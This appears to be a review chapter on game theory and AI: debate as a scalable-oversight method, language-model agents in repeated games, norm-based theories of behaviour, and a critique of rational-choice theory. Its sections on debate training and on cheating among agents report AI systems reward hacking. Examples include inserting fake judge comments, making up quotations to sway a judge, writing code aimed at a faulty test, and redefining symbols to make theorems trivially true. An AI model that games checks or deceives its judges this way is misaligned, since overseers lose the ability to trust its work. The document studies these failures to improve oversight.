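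Whether an honest equilibrium exists depends on the judge. Suppose a question has a true answer and a plausible false one, and that after hearing the best arguments for each, the judge chooses the true one with probability w. If both debaters give the same answer, each wins half the time. A debater who switches from the true answer to the false one wins with probability 1 − w, so honesty is an equilibrium only if w is at least 1/2. If w is 0.4, switching to the false answer raises a debater's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, and the only equilibrium is for both to lie. Because the game is zero-sum and symmetric, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a debater at least an even chance of winning, but it favours the truth only if the judge does.

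If w is exactly 1/2, for instance because the judge has to guess, every combination of answers is an equilibrium. One of these equilibria is honest, but the payoffs give the debaters no reason to prefer it. The true answer must have an advantage for honesty to be the only equilibrium.

Training can fail even when the true answer has that advantage. Irving and colleagues describe debaters that learn to be honest, forget how to respond to lies, and then lose when an opponent starts lying again. In zero-sum games, the average play of low-regret learners approaches equilibrium, and *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) applies low-regret learning to debate, where there are far too many strategies to track separately. But ordinary language model training is not guaranteed to have low regret.

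### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) showed how a dishonest debater can exploit this requirement. Barnes and Christiano had run debates between people on physics questions and changed the rules to stop dishonest tactics. For example, they let a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement, so the opponent could not reinterpret an ambiguous statement later. They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

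A simple case uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them may be far too hard for either debater. Alice claims the number is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges and says neither contains a factor. Bob knows one of these claims is false, but not which. If he guesses, and Alice keeps splitting the range he picks, his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

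Alice can make the same complaint when Bob gives a long, correct argument, by saying that it probably contains a mistake she can't find. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which every step checked so far looks right. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust the factoring trick, but for all the physics questions they studied, they could build false arguments that looked just like honest ones. They keep adding plausible claims that each have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Some of these claims will be false and support the wrong answer, but even the debater who made them doesn't know which.

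Debaters with unlimited computing power could find the flaw, so the PSPACE theorem still holds. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with real debaters, a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or that can survive a few errors. This excludes much expert knowledge, because an expert may be right to trust a conclusion that they cannot break into steps a layperson can check.

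### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden flaws by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads the whole argument and picks one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to work through the argument, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

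A second protocol allows for uncertain human judgement. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because she estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the developer asks a sample of raters whether they see one, and Alice wins if the proportion who do is close enough to 3/4. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that the honest side wins such debates at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly small changes in people's judgements can affect the conclusion.

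The main limitation is that Alice must be able to produce the complete argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer in a few steps of its own reasoning even when an argument that people could check would be too long to produce in full. A debate that explores only part of the long argument can run into obfuscated arguments again.

### Prover-estimator debate

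Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to following a single path but gave Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too low or too high, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a person checks the chosen subclaim, and Alice receives

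direction × (truth − Bob's probability)

Truth is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if false. Direction is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw doesn't help her. If all ten are true and she knows it, she gains 0.1 every time.

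But 0.1 is a small loss for Bob, and he might accept it in order to reject a sound argument. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, his figures are compatible with its being certainly false, because each subclaim could be the one false one a tenth of the time. The protocol therefore raises the stakes in each round, and it also requires Alice's argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its true value, then

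the probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A smaller ρ (rho) means a more stable argument. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so ρ is 4. A 40-step proof fails if any step is wrong, so its ρ is 40.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Alice can earn at least a fixed amount against any Bob if she knows the answers to her subclaims and can find a stable way to divide the problem. They also proved that a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can hold her average payoff below that amount if she often answers wrongly. Only the first guarantee requires stability, so an unstable argument may lead the protocol to reject a true answer but doesn't give a dishonest Alice a way to win.

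Together, these results rule out some dishonest equilibria of the Stackelberg kind, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. If the two conditions on Alice's arguments nearly always hold, she answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she commits first. The theorem does not show that training will reach such an equilibrium.

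A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so Alice can present only a few at a time. Since mathematical proofs may be too unstable for the protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them by computer and using debate for less exact claims.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The two settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that having the right incentives at equilibrium doesn't ensure that training can find that equilibrium. They deny that scale alone explains the failure, but their model had only a billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability, and they trained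 for at most 100 rounds. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how a capable model would do.

### Debates without training

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise a handwritten digit from six random pixels, which it did 59.4% of the time. Two debaters then saw the whole image and took turns revealing six pixels in total, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. The judge chose correctly 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the debater arguing for a false digit didn't have to name it in advance, accuracy with debate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them, which made deception harder than it is in language.

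*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on questions with two possible answers about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model had to argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
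| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. This supports the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least on this task. But the debaters could quote the story, and software verified the quotations, so the judge had reliable evidence.

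Average accuracy also doesn't show that honesty is the best strategy on every question. If a judge is right 76% of the time, there may be questions on which the false answer usually wins. A debater free to choose its answer could lie on those and tell the truth on the rest.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, though consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but made little or no difference on most other tasks. In a version where the model chose its own answer, judges were better at rejecting wrong choices after a debate than after consultancy.

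Results with more capable models have been mixed. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, as Opus 4.5 was when judging debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Their paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, though every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

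*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, in which debate helped most when people were less confident. When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Developers who replace human judges with models can't assume the models will respond to debate as people do.

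### Training debaters to win

The original proposal was a training method, so the most relevant experiments train the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that such training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points and that training consultants produced no similar gain. However, those debaters argued for assigned answers.

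In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its answer. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model learned to play both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge then gave eight verdicts. If six favoured Alice, for example, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison where they rewarded Alice for being correct.

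| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. More importantly, with Bob present, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak later in training. With the judge alone, her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. This stability with Bob present is useful on tasks where nobody knows the correct answers, because the developer wouldn't be able to tell when to stop training.

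Bob didn't become honest, though. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, so he learned to attack nearly everything. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made that judge more accurate.

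Kenton and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solutions improved even as the critic learned to mislead the judge. Training on a game can therefore improve one player's answers even if the game has no equilibrium in which both players are honest.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether training had stabilized by pairing versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training. After about 40% of training, neither was clearly improving against the other, and there was no clear sign of cycling. This is some evidence of stability, but it doesn't establish an equilibrium, because a strategy neither had tried might still beat them.

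Human judges may be vulnerable to persuasion too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth gave language models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, and suggests that the advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. When people had little confidence in their initial answers, true and false arguments from models were equally persuasive. Participants talked to one model with no opponent, as in consultancy, so the study doesn't show whether a rebuttal would have restored that advantage.

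## Whether language-model agents follow payoffs or norms

Researchers trained the game-playing programs in earlier sections to win, so it made sense to ask how close they had come to an equilibrium. Developers train language models first to predict human text and only afterwards with rewards. A model given a new game usually has no training on that game's payoffs and responds to a prompt describing the rules. Equilibrium analysis will predict its response only if the model takes in the payoffs and acts to maximise its own.

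### Cooperation when the end is known

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games against one another and against fixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0.

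The models played a game with a known length of ten rounds. In round 10, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and nobody can punish it afterwards. If both players see this, they expect defection in round 10 and have nothing to gain by cooperating in round 9. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so in equilibrium both players defect in all ten.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 | Overall rate in the prisoner's dilemma |
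|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at least 99% | 56.9% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% | 1.5% |

People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round versions of the game, and usually 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of repeated versions. So GPT-5 Nano is closer to the equilibrium than people are, and Claude is further from it.

Gemini's pattern is also compatible with maximising payoffs. Against an opponent who cooperates until betrayed, always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, always cooperating earns 30, and cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32. A player who thinks it might face such an opponent therefore has good reason to cooperate until the end and then defect.

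Claude's play is harder to explain in this way. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but acknowledges that Claude may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. The second explanation could account for rounds 1 to 9, but round 10 requires no backward reasoning, because defecting earns more there whatever the other player does.

The payoffs were the same for every model, so they can't explain why cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The developer was the best predictor of cooperation, though rates also changed sharply between generations. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Replacing a model with a newer one could therefore greatly change how often an agent cooperates.

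Equilibrium predictions were more accurate in games of pure competition. The models came close to the equilibrium mix of heads and tails in matching pennies. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, they bid truthfully, which is the best strategy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A proposer who expects the other player to care only about money should offer almost nothing, but Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%. People offer about 40% on average.

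A public-goods game poses a similar dilemma for more players. Each player can pay money into a pot, which the experimenter increases and shares equally among them. If four players share a doubled pot, each dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who paid it, so the equilibrium is to pay nothing. Affonso notes that people still contribute about 38% of what they have.

These results give little evidence that reasoning alone makes a model more or less cooperative. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, and its "Thinking" version cooperated 26.5% of the time. That is only one pair, but across all 25 models, reasoning ability also explained less of the variation than the developer did.

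### Older models and turn-taking

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in earlier models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models played 1,224 ten-round games, and each model's score was its earnings as a share of the most it could have earned. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in games of the prisoner's dilemma type and 0.80 in "biased" games, which favor one player.

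GPT-4 did well in the dilemma mainly by defecting. When an opponent defected once and then cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This gave it the highest payoff because the opponent never retaliated. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again, although the payoffs had not changed. Other early models cooperated more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person.

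GPT-4 did poorly in a biased game like the one in which two drones choose a radio channel. Each player earned 10 points for matching on its preferred option, 7 for matching on the other, and nothing if the choices differed. People often take turns in such games. GPT-4 played ten rounds with a program that alternated between the options, but chose its own favourite every time. They matched in only five rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 if it had followed its partner.

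When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 got the pattern right from round 5 onwards. When the researchers had it make this prediction before choosing its own move, it coordinated much better, including with people. It had originally failed because it didn't use information that would have helped it earn more, not because it was selfish or lacked the information. In a similar test, *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated game, while pairs of Llama 3.1 405B mostly still failed to.

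### A proof that reasoning agents approach equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks whether models could reach equilibrium just by playing, with no extra training. The proof builds on Kalai and Lehrer's result about players who update their beliefs about an opponent's whole strategy. Their players always choose the best response to those beliefs. Language models produce their answers by random sampling, so Kang studies agents that follow a looser procedure:

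1. The agent starts with a finite list of strategies the other player might be using and gives each a probability.
2. After each round, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so strategies that predicted the other's moves badly become less likely.
3. It draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities.
4. It plays the best response to that strategy for the rest of the game.

Drawing a single strategy is worse than weighing them all, but Kang shows that the loss is limited. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and pₖ is the probability of strategy k, then

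loss ≤ 1 − Σ pₖ²

Suppose an agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to cooperate until betrayed or to choose each move by tossing a coin. The loss could be as much as 0.5. If the agent cooperates and sees five cooperative moves in a row, cooperating until betrayed becomes 32 times as likely as coin-tossing, and the limit on the loss falls to about 0.06.

Kang proves that if every player follows this procedure, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The main conditions are:

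- The game has no fixed end, and everyone sees all past moves.
- Each agent's list includes the strategy the other is really using.
- Play eventually makes negligible the probability of every listed strategy that would give the agent a different decision problem from the true one.
- Each agent carries out the plan it selects.
- The game is not of a type, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which learning and best response can conflict.

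The second condition is demanding because the other player is learning too. Kang points out that a fixed way of learning is still a fixed rule for choosing the next move from past moves, so an agent can in principle have it on the list, but a short list of simple strategies could easily leave it out. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the players take to reach an equilibrium or determine which one they reach. In an endless prisoner's dilemma between patient players, both permanent defection and permanent cooperation would satisfy it.

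Kang tested three procedures on copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model, in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the turn-taking game and a market in which a seller chooses a product's quality before knowing whether the buyer will buy. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200 over 20 runs.

| Procedure | Play matched some equilibrium | Play followed a named cooperative plan | Same plan, with payoffs hidden |
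|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly, with reasoning off | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then choose | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infer a strategy, then plan ahead | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first column's criterion is easy to meet, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count in the prisoner's dilemma, so the second column is more informative. Planning over many rounds nearly always produced the cooperative plan, while predicting one move ahead, which had helped GPT-4 take turns, never did. Cooperation may therefore depend more on what a model reasons about than on how much it reasons.

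But the successful agents had a lot of help. The prompt described the cooperative plan and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. The language model only predicted the opponent's strategy, and a separate routine simulated a set of possible replies and picked the one with the highest payoff. The experiment shows that a program built around a language model can behave as the theorem describes, but not that language models do so unaided.

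In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the important question is which equilibrium a society reaches. They define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. In their imagined 2027 scenario, rival booking systems learn to reserve tables their users may not need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people can't get a table even though fully booked restaurants have empty ones. Each system does its own job well. On this view, making each agent better at responding to the others would not solve the problem, because good responses can sustain a bad equilibrium.

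### The theory of appropriateness

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, offer an account of decisions that uses no payoffs. They propose it for people, whom they model as having something like a language model in their brains, and then apply it to AI. An agent behaves as if it had answered three questions, which come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen:

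1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. Who am I, or what role do I have?
3. How would someone like me normally act here?

The agent answers by pattern completion, which means predicting how a sequence is likely to continue. Suppose Alice recalls the sentences "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples", and she now sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple, so she does. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A memory that people must not eat apples has the same effect, and it will also influence her in other situations involving apples. When she recalls something often enough, it becomes part of the prediction network and affects her without being recalled.

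Leibo and colleagues define a sanction as anything said or done that conveys social approval or disapproval. A norm exists when a whole community conventionally encourages a behaviour or discourages its opposite. Some norms are explicit rules, while others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. In this model, a scolding works by entering the agent's memory and changing the predicted answer to the third question. The scolding may also be aimed at someone else. For example, people learn what is appropriate for a president from complaints the president never hears.

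The theory explains why people care so much about choices with no practical consequences. Leibo and colleagues mention a bloody religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. A community could have settled on either, but no individual could change the practice alone.

They had already put the idea into software with Concordia, which Vezhnevets and colleagues introduced in 2023. In Concordia, language models play characters in a simulated world, much as people do in a tabletop role-playing game. Each character has a memory and describes in words what it tries to do. A game master then decides what happens and tells the characters what they observe. If a character throws an axe at Alice, the game master might report that it missed. The formal version of this world has states, actions and observations like a Markov game, but it has no rewards. A researcher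 can therefore run a simulation without first deciding what the characters want, although much of that then comes from the language model's training.

An experiment in Diplomacy hints that social ties can hold a model back. Duffy and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even when it had a large army, and wondered whether this made it reluctant to take territory from allies. Without negotiation, o3 beat the model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on their scoring system. With negotiation, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. The smaller lead is consistent with o3 being held back by obligation to its allies, but Kimi-K2 may instead have gained more from negotiation.

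### How cheating spreads among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides a better test because its experiments changed social cues one at a time. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating meant breaking this rule to pass the faulty test.

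In the main team experiment, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents working alone had cheated 7% of the time. The next table gives results from several experiments with the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between them mean little.

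| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat with no label and no sentence about acceptance | 64% |
| The same, plus a warning from an honest teammate | 21% |
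| An accepted cheat, plus a warning | 82% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the team instructions also contained the sentence about acceptance. With that sentence always present, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The effect was larger for GPT-4.1, from 9% to 86%, and smaller for gpt-5.6-terra, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. This may not hold across Anthropic's models, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

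Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the networks had not developed a lasting norm of cheating.

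Agents can start cheating without anyone planting the first example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found it could make unproven theorems trivially true by redefining their symbols. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

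### Payoffs, imitation or norms

If agents cheat for a payoff, the most likely payoff is having their work accepted. This would explain why the sentence about acceptance led agents to cheat even when they had nobody to copy. It would also explain why 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did when the record was empty. But an agent cheating to get its work accepted should avoid a method that has just earned a teammate a penalty, and two-thirds of the agents used it anyway.

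Imitation better explains those agents' behavior. A cheat in the record shows how to pass a test that every correct solution fails, and it works however it is labeled. But the agents weren't simply copying text, because every cheat in the first experiment was original code. Imitation also can't explain why changing only the label made such a difference. The agents could run the visible tests themselves, so they didn't need a label to find out whether the code would pass.

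Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for cheating. Vaid also searched a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the internal activity that appeared when a prompt said cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35, though the margins of error overlap.

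The effect of warnings also supports a norm-based explanation. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. A teammate's approval of cheating had almost no effect. When the cheater recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. The agents seem to have treated the system's acceptance as authoritative and to have given weight to a teammate's opinion only when it reminded them of the rule.

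The best explanation therefore combines permission with a working method. Payoffs alone explain the results worst, mainly because of the penalised cheats. Leibo and colleagues' theory can fit both parts, since an example and a sign of approval each change what an agent is likely to do next. It also fits how agents behaved on a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. The tendency seems to have depended on the agent still being able to see the earlier exchange.

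### Whether the theories can be told apart

A defender of utility theory could reply that these agents maximise a payoff that includes following norms. Suppose Claude gets an extra k points of utility whenever it cooperates. In round 10 of Affonso's game, defecting gains it 2 points if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so Claude will cooperate whenever k is above 2. Under Samuelson's definition, which infers utility from behaviour, some such k must exist if the behaviour is consistent.

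Leibo and colleagues accept that a reward-based theory can fit all the facts. They argue that theirs can too, because a good enough pattern completer that reads "the goal is to maximise r" will choose the action that maximises r. They prefer pattern completion because it is simpler. It doesn't require a researcher to invent a reward function, and it explains where tastes come from. Someone who grew up with folk music remembers enjoying it, concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it, and chooses it again. A theory that starts from fixed preferences needs an extra mechanism to explain this.

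The comparison is less one-sided than they suggest. Pattern completion avoids a reward function only by relying on a network already trained on a vast amount of human behaviour. Unless a researcher can say in advance what that network will predict, the theory can explain any result afterwards, just as a flexible utility function can.

Both theories become testable when researchers fix the details in one setting and use them to predict behaviour in another, as Erev and Roth did with their learning model. A value of k that fits the prisoner's dilemma should also help predict behaviour in other games. Affonso found that a model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma did little to predict how much it demanded in bargaining, so a general taste for generosity doesn't fit the results well. A narrower taste for cooperating might, but each new exception makes the utility function more like a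 list of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Experimenters can also change payoffs and social cues separately. When Akata and colleagues gradually altered the payoffs in the turn-taking game, GPT-4 switched to whichever option now had the higher payoff. When they mentioned that other players make mistakes, it became more forgiving even though the payoffs were the same. Predicting GPT-4's behavior therefore requires accounting for both influences.

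The two theories also answer partly different questions. Pattern completion concerns how one agent chooses, while equilibrium concerns whether a behaviour will last once everyone responds to it. Leibo and colleagues describe an established norm as a self-enforcing equilibrium, because people who depart from it face pressure to return. Vaid's advice to designers makes sense under either theory. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which removes both the reward for cheating and the sign of approval, and that warnings reach the team before the system accepts anything. Vaid has not tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. That test would show more directly how much of the effect comes from the example itself.

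## The charge that game theory reduces agency to calculation

Leibo and colleagues offer appropriateness as a rival explanation of agents' behavior. Other critics worry more about what happens when people accept utility theory as an account of reason itself and build institutions and machines based on it.

### Amadae's history of the prisoner's dilemma

The political scientist S. M. Amadae makes the fullest historical version of the charge in *Prisoners of Reason* (2015). She traces the prisoner's dilemma to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that hoped to use game theory in nuclear strategy. Theorists later applied it to arms control, market exchange, voting, pollution and the reasons for having a government at all.

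In Weird Economies' podcast interview *The Game at War with the World*, the guest argues that a model of how enemies behave came to be applied to everyone. Classical liberals such as Adam Smith expected people to pursue their own interests without harming others, and to keep agreements if others did. The game theorist's rational actor, by contrast, breaks agreements whenever he gains by it. In her example of a car sale, buyer and seller each want to leave with both the car and the money. Smith's traders needed only a small state, she says, but a society that expects everyone to cheat needs a great deal of policing.

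Amadae describes five ways a prisoner might reason. A commando stays silent out of duty. A team member stays silent because that is best for the pair. A third stays silent because she reasons that two people in the same position will choose alike, and that both do better by staying silent. A fourth would stay silent if she could be sure her partner would, but confesses out of fear. The fifth confesses because it shortens her sentence whatever her partner does. According to Amadae, most game theorists accept only the fifth as rational.

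The fourth and fifth prisoners both confess, but reassurance would change only the fourth one's mind. Amadae makes the same point about the Cold War with two sets of payoffs:

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 2 | 3 |
| Only the other side disarms | 3 | 2 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |
| Only this side disarms | 0 | 0 |

Under the stag-hunt payoffs, a government should disarm if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to disarm, but under the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs it should arm even if it is certain the other side will disarm. A government that mistook a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma might therefore give up on inspections that could have worked.

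Both columns use ordinary game theory, so the example doesn't show that the theory can't accommodate trust. Amadae's stronger complaint is that theorists applying it tend to use payoffs that are easy to measure, such as money or years in prison, and then conclude that defection is rational. She calls game theory "impeccable as an abstract analytic system", and elsewhere accepts that it helps people understand systems governed by strategic competition.

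Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, adds that this idea of reason leaves out understanding. If a rational decision is whatever a fixed set of instructions produces, neither the person deciding nor the analyst has to understand the problem. She thinks this made it easier to equate human reasoning with a machine's, and to justify nuclear plans that made no sense to the people they supposedly protected. Calculation without understanding was enough for Pluribus to win at poker, but the rules of poker define winning, whereas nuclear planners had to decide what would count as winning a war.

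### Care and promises as payoffs

The game theorist Ken Binmore has a standard reply, which Amadae discusses. If players care about one another, the payoffs should include that. Suppose each government in the prisoner's-dilemma column adds w times the other's payoff to its own:

| | Disarming is worth | Arming is worth |
|---|---|---|
| If the other side disarms | 2 + 2w | 3 |
| If the other side arms | 3w | 1 + w |

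Disarming is better in both rows when w is above 1/2, so governments that care about each other more than half as much as they care about themselves are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Payoffs can also reflect the value of keeping a promise. Suppose each government would lose 1.5 by betraying a partner that had kept its word. The payoff from arming against a disarmed partner then falls from 3 to 1.5, below the 2 from mutual disarmament, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Each side should disarm if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

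Amadae answers that it is hard to say how much one person gains from another's welfare, which is true and a serious practical problem. She also argues that players in a game rank outcomes without regard to how they came about, which leaves no place for promises or fair play. This second claim is too strong, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't restrict what an outcome can include. For example, "we both armed" and "we both armed after promising not to" can be different outcomes with different utilities.

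But a person who considers a promise binding may refuse to weigh it against anything. The penalty of 1.5 describes her correctly only while she would gain no more than 1.5 by breaking the promise. If she would not risk breaking her word for any gain, her preferences violate continuity, like those of the taxi that put safety first. Utility theory can represent people who value honesty highly, but not people who give it absolute priority.

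Game theorists also reply that their theory explains cooperation, since even selfish players can sustain it if they are patient and keep meeting. Amadae objects that this requires the same two players to meet repeatedly with no known end, which is a poor model of politics among millions. Erev and Roth's prisoner's dilemma experiment supports her, because people cooperated far less when the experimenter kept changing their partners.

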